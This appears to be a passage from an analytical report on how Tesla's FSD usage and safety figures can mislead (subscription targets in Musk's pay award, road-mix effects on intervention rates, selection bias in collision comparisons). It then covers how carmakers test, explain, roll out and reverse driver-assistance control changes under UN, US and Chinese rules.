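Tesla's footnote defines active subscriptions "in accordance with our 2025 CEO Performance Award", the share package for Elon Musk. The award has 12 parts, each worth about 1% of the company. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Proposes $1 Trillion Compensation Plan for Elon Musk* (2025), Musk earns a part only when Tesla reaches both a market-value target and an operational target. One operational target is 10 million active FSD subscriptions. Shareholders approved the award on 6 November 2025. Of the votes for or against, about 77% were in favour, according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025).

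At 1.74 million, Tesla is a little over a sixth of the way to the target. If it kept adding 260,000 a quarter, it would need about eight more years, just within the award's ten-year span. Tesla therefore has to sustain its fastest growth so far or exceed it. It would help to improve FSD's driving, lower prices, launch in new countries, include a paid subscription with more new cars, and design controls that lead people to use FSD often enough to keep paying.

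The target does not show that Tesla changed any control for this reason. It may even have made the figure more reliable, because its written definition excludes free trials, which a company might otherwise count, and outsiders would notice if the definition changed. But the target rewards subscriptions whether or not drivers understand what they are paying for. The award that Rivian announced for its chief executive the same month depends instead on profit and share price, according to Asianet Newsable.

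Total miles have also served as a target. Musk had said that Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of real driving to make unsupervised driving safe, according to a 新浪汽车 report from when the total passed that mark. An easy motorway mile counts as much toward such a target as a difficult city mile.

### How more motorway driving doubles a score

Miles between interventions is the closest of these figures to a measure of quality, because it reflects how often drivers found the car's behaviour unacceptable. A search found no current official figure of this kind from Tesla. The figures that circulate for any system deserve caution, because they depend on where people drive.

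A hypothetical system needs one intervention per 100 miles on motorways and one per 10 miles in the city. Its owners use it for 100 miles on each type of road, so they intervene once on the motorway and ten times in the city. That makes 11 interventions in 200 miles, or about 18 miles per intervention. Then an update makes the system easier to start on motorways, and the owners use it there for 400 miles instead of 100.

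| System | Motorway miles | City miles | Interventions | Miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 1 + 10 | 18 |
| Original, more motorway use | 400 | 100 | 4 + 10 | 36 |
| 25% better on both roads, more city use | 100 | 400 | 0.8 + 32 | 15 |

In the second row, the score doubles although the car drives exactly as before. In the third row, the system goes 25% further between interventions on both kinds of road, but the overall score falls below where it started because owners trust the system with more city driving. Either publishing a separate figure for each type of road or calculating every version's score for the same mix of roads would prevent both misleading changes.

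With Tesla's actual mix of roads, this effect would have worked against the company. If the invented system's share of highway miles had matched the dossier's figure for each year, its score would have fallen from 26 in 2024 to 23 in 2025 simply because proportionally more of the driving was off the highway. Dropping the brake press could also lower a score, by adding starts in car parks and side streets.

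The score also depends on what counts as an intervention. A driver may grab the wheel to avoid a crash, press the accelerator because the car is going too slowly, or take over to use a different entrance to the car park. Removing FSD's maximum speed setting may have added interventions by drivers who only wanted to go slightly slower. Drivers also learn where FSD performs badly, and if they switch it off before a difficult junction, the score leaves out any failure that would have happened there.

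People also differ in how long they wait before taking over. According to the dossier, Tesla trains the engineers who test FSD in Europe to use it "with as little human input as possible". This is a sensible way to learn what the software does by itself, but those drivers' intervention rate would be a poor guide to how often an ordinary owner takes over.

Tesla publishes miles between collisions. Drive Tesla Canada gives the figures from February 2026 as one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 2.2 million in Teslas driven by hand with active safety features. The FSD figure measures the software and the supervising driver together, so a car that made a dangerous mistake every day would still score well if its driver corrected every one in time.

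### Where people choose to switch it on

In the dossier, Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in Teslas driven by hand on the same class of road. It says it could not account for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, which "could influence where and when drivers choose to engage FSD (Supervised)" and introduce "potential selection effects". It cautions against treating the results "as causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

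Suppose, for example, that FSD and human drivers are equally safe in the same weather, and that driving in snow or heavy rain is three times as dangerous as driving in good weather. If 20% of manual driving but only 5% of FSD driving takes place in bad weather, FSD will appear to have 21% fewer collisions per mile, entirely because drivers switch it off in such conditions.

Selection of that size would not be enough to explain a reduction of 69%, or even 40%. Several such effects together could explain more, but some could make the reduction look smaller than it is, for example if people switch FSD on when they are tired. Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities avoid part of the problem, because the driver does not choose the road. Its engineers' record of no collisions caused by FSD in 793,000 European miles is less informative. Tesla estimates that American drivers in general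 have one major collision per 660,000 miles, and even at that rate there would be about a 30% chance of having none in 793,000 miles.

Tesla is less cautious when it writes for the public. In its method note, it calls the comparison with its own manually driven cars "the most direct and statistically valid" and the improvement "clear and undeniable". The dossier's more cautious wording better reflects what the data can support.

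Comparison groups can change as well. Drive Tesla Canada notes that Tesla's category for driving with active safety features no longer includes driving on Autopilot. The gap between FSD and that category can therefore widen or narrow from one report to the next because the category's definition changed.

### What sustained use can tell

Usage figures are still some evidence of quality, because people stop using things that frighten or annoy them. Over a year, growing numbers of Chevrolet Equinox owners switched off a beeping lane warning, and some of the FSD users whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed stopped using it for weeks after a bad release. If millions of people let a car steer on their way to work every day, and could easily do otherwise, they must find it at least tolerable. They have also used it on far more roads than any tester could.

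The inference from use to quality is strongest when four conditions hold.

A change to the controls may increase use even if drivers think no better of the system than before. For example, the system may have become easier to start, or drivers may no longer be able to use cruise control without steering assistance.

Drivers who leave a system on are expressing a preference if they can turn it off with one touch and keep everything else the car offers. The owner of a redesigned Model Y who has to open a menu to get plain cruise control may put up with automatic steering to avoid the trouble.

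Usage is better evidence of a system's value when drivers know the price and pay it themselves. Use during a free month shows curiosity, and someone who spent $8,000 may use a system partly to justify the expense. A driver who renews a $99 subscription has reason each month to ask whether it is worth the money.

If the same people keep using a feature on familiar roads, they have had time to find its faults, and the novelty has worn off. Total use can also grow because new drivers keep trying the feature for a month each.

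Tesla's figures for early 2026 meet some of these conditions. The brake press had been off by default since October, and from mid-February new customers could only subscribe. Daily miles per subscription nevertheless rose from about 13 to 23 between January and late April. Better weather and free trials may account for part of this, but so large an increase is reasonable evidence that many customers liked what FSD did for them. The figures for late 2025 are weaker evidence because too much changed at once.

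Even when all four conditions hold, usage reflects only the qualities that drivers experience for themselves. They notice jerky braking and wrong turns within days, but few will ever see a serious failure. At 23 FSD miles a day and one major collision per 5.3 million miles, a driver would go more than 600 years, on average, before having one. If the system became twice as dangerous, the average would still be over 300 years, so drivers would be unlikely to notice the change and cancel. Heavy use can therefore show that a system is comfortable and convenient, but not that it is safe or that drivers know which mode they are in.

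### Questions to put to a usage claim

- Which cars, countries and dates does the figure cover, and has the definition changed since the last one?
- If it is a share or a rate, do the top and bottom of the fraction describe the same cars?
- Does it include free trials, test drivers or people who have paid but never use the system?
- How much of the driving was on motorways, and is there a separate figure for each type of road?
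- What happened to the controls, the defaults, the price and the number of cars with access over the same period?
- How many people stopped using the system or cancelled?
- Does anyone's pay, or a promise to investors, depend on the number?

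## Telling drivers about a change, and what the rules require

A recent amendment to the UN rules for Level 2 systems lets carmakers change how these systems respond to the brake pedal. Under the original Regulation No 171, a driver who braked had to take a separate action before speed control could resume. The amended version took effect on 26 September 2025, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025). In the text published by Spain's official gazette, BOE, the car may return to its set speed automatically if the braking slowed it by no more than 30 km/h in two seconds, a limit that covers most everyday braking.

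Suppose a carmaker uses this freedom in an update, so that touching the brake only pauses the speed control instead of turning it off as before. Drivers in heavy traffic would probably like not having to press the button again. But someone who brakes for a sharp bend and then releases the pedal, expecting the car to coast, will feel it speed up. The amended rules require the acceleration to be gradual, which makes the surprise less dangerous but does not prevent it.

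The carmaker can do several things to protect drivers from that surprise, and all of them cost time or money or annoy somebody.

### Testing on drivers with old habits

The carmaker needs to test the new brake behaviour on drivers who have used the old one for years, because they are most at risk. Drivers new to the system can only show whether the new behaviour is easy to learn. On the test track, the long-time users read the release note, drive several laps with the assistance on, and then brake for a bend while counting backwards in sevens, so that they are too busy to think about the pedal. The testers count how many brake a second time when the car speeds up, and ask the drivers what they had expected.

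A small test can show that a design is bad, but not that it is safe. If none of 30 drivers makes a mistake, the share of all drivers who would make one could still be nearly 10%, or almost 100,000 drivers in a fleet of a million cars. Ruling out a share above 1% takes about 300 drivers without a single mistake.

Testing also delays the update, which matters if the same update repairs a dangerous fault. The carmaker should then send the repair at once with the old brake behaviour and hold back the new behaviour until testing is finished. That is impossible when the control change is itself the repair, as with the single-pull setting. If a fault causes two serious crashes a month, about six would happen during a three-month test and about one during a two-week test. The shorter test should still reveal the most common mistakes.

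### Explaining the change in the car

The explanation has to appear when the driver next gets into the parked car, with a one-line reminder when the assistance first comes on, because a driver who is braking for a bend can't read a message about the brake. The explanation can be as short as "After light braking, the car now speeds up again by itself." Showing it in the car reaches people who never open the release notes.

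Carmakers already have to show a message at about that moment. The amended regulation requires a visual reminder to stay involved in the driving, no later than when the system first becomes active after each start. A driver who sees the same reminder on every drive will probably stop reading it, and may then overlook a new message in the same place. The notice about the brake should therefore look different and should not reappear once the driver has responded to it.

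Asking drivers to acknowledge a message makes it more likely that somebody has at least seen it. Under the amended regulation, cars that start manoeuvres such as lane changes by themselves must prompt the driver to confirm having read and understood the information about the system. The prompt must appear at least once a month, while the car is stationary. If the car can tell its drivers apart, the interval may be three months, and it need not prompt anyone who has already responded. Prompting each driver separately would also help in households where only one person reads release notes.

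Drivers can tap "I have read this" in a second, so the tap is little evidence that they read or understood the message. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to Regulation 171 that neither the rules nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers review and understand the materials. A question would work better. The screen could show one about what the car will do after light braking, with two possible answers. Some owners would find this patronising and others would guess, but anyone who chose the wrong answer would then see the right one.

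### How many drivers take the lesson

Owners in focus groups for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) said they had learned to use their cars' technology mainly by trial and error. They wanted to learn in the car and at their own pace, but they rejected the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff.

The researchers then ran a road study to see who would accept a lesson without being told to. They told participants that the car, a 2023 Ford Mustang Mach-E, was a prototype electric car, and asked them to drive it along a 107-mile route and use its Level 2 system. Everyone had a flip-book on the passenger seat. Half could also watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive lessons at set points along the route.

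More than 80% of those offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and most appeared to pay attention. Participants were significantly more likely to report using these lessons than the video or the flip-book. But study volunteers driving an unfamiliar car have more reason to listen than an owner on the way to work. The researchers also chose straight stretches with light traffic for the lessons, which a carmaker could not easily do for every owner, and they did not test whether the lessons worked.

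Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) tested that in the two training experiments mentioned earlier, each with 60 people. In the first, everyone learned what adaptive cruise control and two kinds of steering assistance do, how to switch them on and off, and when they work poorly, such as in bad weather. One group also answered questions and received feedback. Another was also taught about distraction and about trusting the car too much. The second experiment compared video lessons with lessons in a real car, and watching with practising.

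Knowledge improved most with feedback, and more in a real car than by video. The benefit of feedback is a reason to put a question on the screen instead of an "OK" button. The researchers also tested participants in a simulator, in situations that the assistance could not handle, and did not find that these methods led to better decisions. But each group had only about 15 to 20 people, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit. Because everyone received some training, the experiments compare one lesson with another and don't show how untrained drivers would have decided.

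Zhang and colleagues review other studies with similar results. In a 2019 study, information based on owner's manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over. In a 2020 study, practice in the car led to better use of adaptive cruise control than a manual or a video did. Drivers may therefore learn the new brake behaviour best by reading what to expect and then trying it once on an empty road.

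### A few cars first

The carmaker could send the update to 1,000 cars, then to 20,000, and then to the rest. If the new brake behaviour confuses people in the first groups, the carmaker can stop before most owners encounter it. But the first group is too small to reliably reveal rare crashes. Suppose the change causes one crash in every 100,000 drives. A thousand cars making two drives a day complete 28,000 drives in two weeks, so there is about a three-in-four chance that none of them crashes because of the change. Among 20,000 cars, there would be five or six such crashes in the same two weeks.

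In the early stages, the carmaker therefore has to look for smaller mistakes that happen often.

| What the logs show | Possible mistake | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The driver brakes again just after the car speeds up | The driver expected the car to coast | Traffic ahead slowed again |
| The driver starts the assistance and cancels it within seconds | The driver expected a different mode | The driver is trying out the update |
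| The driver presses the button after braking, although speed control has already resumed | The driver thinks it is still off | None likely |
| The driver turns the wheel against the assistance more often | The car enters bends faster than the driver expects | The driver is using it on more winding roads |

Most of these have an innocent explanation, so the carmaker has to compare the updated cars with cars that haven't received the update yet. Suppose that after braking lightly, drivers brake again within five seconds 4% of the time in the cars without the update and 9% of the time in the updated ones. The carmaker should have decided beforehand what difference would stop the release, for example a doubling, because once an update is out, the people who built it will be inclined to explain away a bad figure.

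Releasing an update in stages also has drawbacks. For a few weeks, two identical cars in one household may respond differently to the brake, and advice from an owners' forum may be wrong for the person reading it. If the update contains a safety repair, the last cars to receive it keep the fault longest. The carmaker can shorten the stages in that case, but skipping the first one would be rash.

### The way back

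UN Regulation No 156, on software updates, requires that a car can restore the previous version if an update fails, according to a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis (Zastrow, 2021). This requirement doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but confuses drivers. For those cases, the carmaker needs its own way to reverse the change, ideally a software switch that restores the old brake behaviour without affecting the rest of the update.

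Reversing the change alters the control a second time. In the first week, hardly anyone has got used to the new brake, so reversing the change mostly helps. A year later, a driver may expect the car to pick up speed after braking and be surprised when it keeps slowing with a lorry close behind. It is therefore better to decide early whether to reverse the change, based on drivers' small mistakes, than to wait for crash statistics.

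### A remedy with an off switch

Owners often want the old control back, and the carmaker has little reason to refuse if the change was only for convenience. An owner who would rather confirm each start with the brake puts nobody at risk by keeping that step. Offering the old control also spares the people with the strongest habits from relearning. The main drawback is that the carmaker has to test and explain two versions.

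A safety remedy also protects other people on the road, who can't control the owner's settings. Suppose a remedy prevents 60% of a certain kind of crash in the cars that use it. If 30% of owners switch it off, it prevents 42% of those crashes across the fleet. If those owners would also be twice as likely as the rest to have such a crash without the remedy, the figure falls to 32%. NHTSA made this kind of objection to the single-pull setting, which owners could turn off again at will.

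Making a remedy compulsory also has drawbacks. Some drivers will make mistakes in the first weeks that they would not have made with the old control, and a few may dislike the new behaviour enough to stop using the assistance. A carmaker could ease the change by offering the old control for another 60 days, but that would only postpone the relearning.

A better compromise is to let owners keep the old control if the car protects them in another way. For example, an owner could choose to have cruise control stay on after a swerve if the steering wheel then vibrated until the driver was clearly steering. The carmaker would have to show that the alternative prevents about as many crashes as the remedy does. If no alternative works as well, owners should not be able to turn the remedy off.

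### What Regulation 171 covers and leaves out

Regulation 171 requires carmakers to have strategies for keeping drivers aware of the current mode, and to design displays and controls so that drivers don't confuse the Level 2 system with other systems in the car. The Level 2 system's controls must be clearly distinguishable, for example by shape, colour or spacing, although one control may have several functions. These clauses deal with confusion between systems that are in the car at the same time, and do not mention the confusion an update can cause by changing what a control does.

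When a driver switches the system off, the regulation bars any other function from automatically taking over continuous control of speed or steering. Turning the wheel counts as an override, not as switching the system off, so the regulation seems to allow a car either to keep cruise control on after a swerve or to turn it off.

Only a deliberate action by the driver may switch the system on. A touch on the screen probably satisfies this, whether or not the driver also presses the brake. The system must be off each time the car is started, but this rule does not reset the system's settings. If an update changes a control assignment overnight, the new assignment is still in place the next morning. Tesla's collision evasion can start FSD during manual driving and then keep driving, which seems hard to reconcile with the requirement for a deliberate action unless regulators treat it as an emergency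 system.

Regulation 171 also requires that the driver be able to set a maximum speed, and it bars the car from offering a default margin above the speed limit. American owners have argued about this, but the regulation does not apply in North America, where FSD version 14 has no maximum speed setting. In Europe, Tesla would need to provide one or obtain an exemption, which is the purpose of its European dossier.

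The regulation requires carmakers to provide free information in addition to the manual, in language a non-technical reader can follow. This information must explain the modes, how to activate and override the system, and what the system's messages mean, and it must not mislead customers about what the system can do. But carmakers do not have to point out what has changed since a driver last read the information.

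The approval authority is better informed than drivers are. A carmaker's application must describe how drivers activate, deactivate and override the system, and the carmaker must notify the authority of every modification to the system's design. If bad effects are unlikely, the authority may revise the file. Otherwise it can ask for more tests or require a new approval. A reassigned button would probably count as a modification, but how closely anyone examined it would depend on the authority.

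Carmakers also have to report to the authority at least once a year on the distance driven with the system active, how often the system switched itself off, and how often the car had to respond to a driver who had stopped reacting. If the system changed significantly during the year, the carmaker must separate the figures. Carmakers do not have to report driver overrides or mistaken activations, which are the most useful figures for judging a control change, but the authority and the carmaker can agree to add them.

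The 2025 amendments gave drivers more to keep track of. On motorways, at up to 130 km/h, a car may now operate without prompting drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and it may start manoeuvres by itself. It must show whether it can start them in the current mode or has to wait for the driver. The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted further amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), covers manoeuvres that the car starts by itself on roads other than motorways, or while it is not prompting the driver to keep hands on the wheel.

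Some countries were uncomfortable with the pace. In January 2026 China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The chair of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments was meant to add new uses, not correct safety problems, which does not answer the question. Norway also worried that the new freedoms would bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving. All 41 countries present did vote for guidance on exchanging information about incidents through a common database, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025).

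### What Regulation 156 lets owners find out

UNECE's Regulation 156 entitles the vehicle user to know, before an over-the-air update, its purpose, any changes to the car's functions, how long it will take, which functions will be unavailable during the update, and how to carry it out safely. One notice may cover several updates with similar content. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether the update succeeded, what it changed, and whether the manual has changed too.

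The carmaker must make this information available, but it does not have to ensure that anyone reads it or show a message when a driver first uses the changed control. A line in the release notes is therefore enough to comply.

Carmakers must also keep a record of each update that states its purpose, the functions it may affect, any effect on approved systems, and confirmation that it passed its checks. An investigator could use these records, instead of archived release notes, to find out when a control changed. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) reports that a revised version of the regulation was under discussion in September 2025, and that carmakers might have to change their procedures for managing updates to meet it.

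### Recalls and ordinary updates in the United States

In American law, whether an update must be a recall depends on the reason for it. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a carmaker must recall cars that have a safety-related defect or fail to meet a federal safety standard, even if a wireless update can fix them. It must report the problem to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it exists, and it must notify owners and repair the cars free of charge. In early 2024, for example, Tesla recalled about 2.2 million cars because the lettering on some warning lights was smaller than the standards require, and it enlarged the lettering with an update.

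A carmaker can send out any other change as an ordinary release, without prior approval. No federal standard specifies how a driver starts or cancels lane centring, so a carmaker may reassign a button at any time, provided the result isn't a safety defect.

The hard cases are updates that make a car safer when the carmaker denies that the car had a defect. In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall for an update that helped Autopilot detect the lights of emergency vehicles. Carmakers have reasons to call such an update an "improvement", since a recall involves letters to owners and public documents. Drivers benefit from a recall because the notice must describe the danger, which a release note need not do.

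The same law applies when a carmaker undoes a change. Withdrawing the new brake behaviour because owners dislike it is an ordinary update, but if the behaviour has proved dangerous, the carmaker is repairing a defect and has to file a recall, even if every car has the old behaviour back the same day.

### China and the rating bodies

China has its own mandatory standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496, which began to apply to new models in January 2026 and is similar in scope to Regulation 156. In February 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator told carmakers to file over-the-air updates with the authorities and to follow the recall rules when an update fixes a defect.

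Two months later, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, the ministry told carmakers not to use updates to test and improve driver assistance on customers' cars without approval. This would prevent the worst kind of experiment, but it could also make a staged release harder, because sending a change to 1,000 customers and watching for mistakes is a kind of test. China's representative told the UN meeting in January 2026 that the country was following Regulation 171 closely while developing a corresponding national standard for Level 2 systems.

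Rating bodies can't forbid a design, but carmakers want good ratings from them. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars, uses the protocol in *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2025) to assess how well a car monitors its driver. It also assesses the car's controls for driving, comfort and entertainment.

In the United States, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in Level 2 systems in March 2024 and gave 11 of the 14 systems its lowest grade. Its criteria require that lane centring not discourage the driver from steering, so a system loses credit if it switches off whenever the driver adjusts the car's path. That gives carmakers a reason to choose the cooperative steering that NHTSA found in Autopilot's competitors. But a rating applies to the software version tested, and an update can change the controls soon afterwards.
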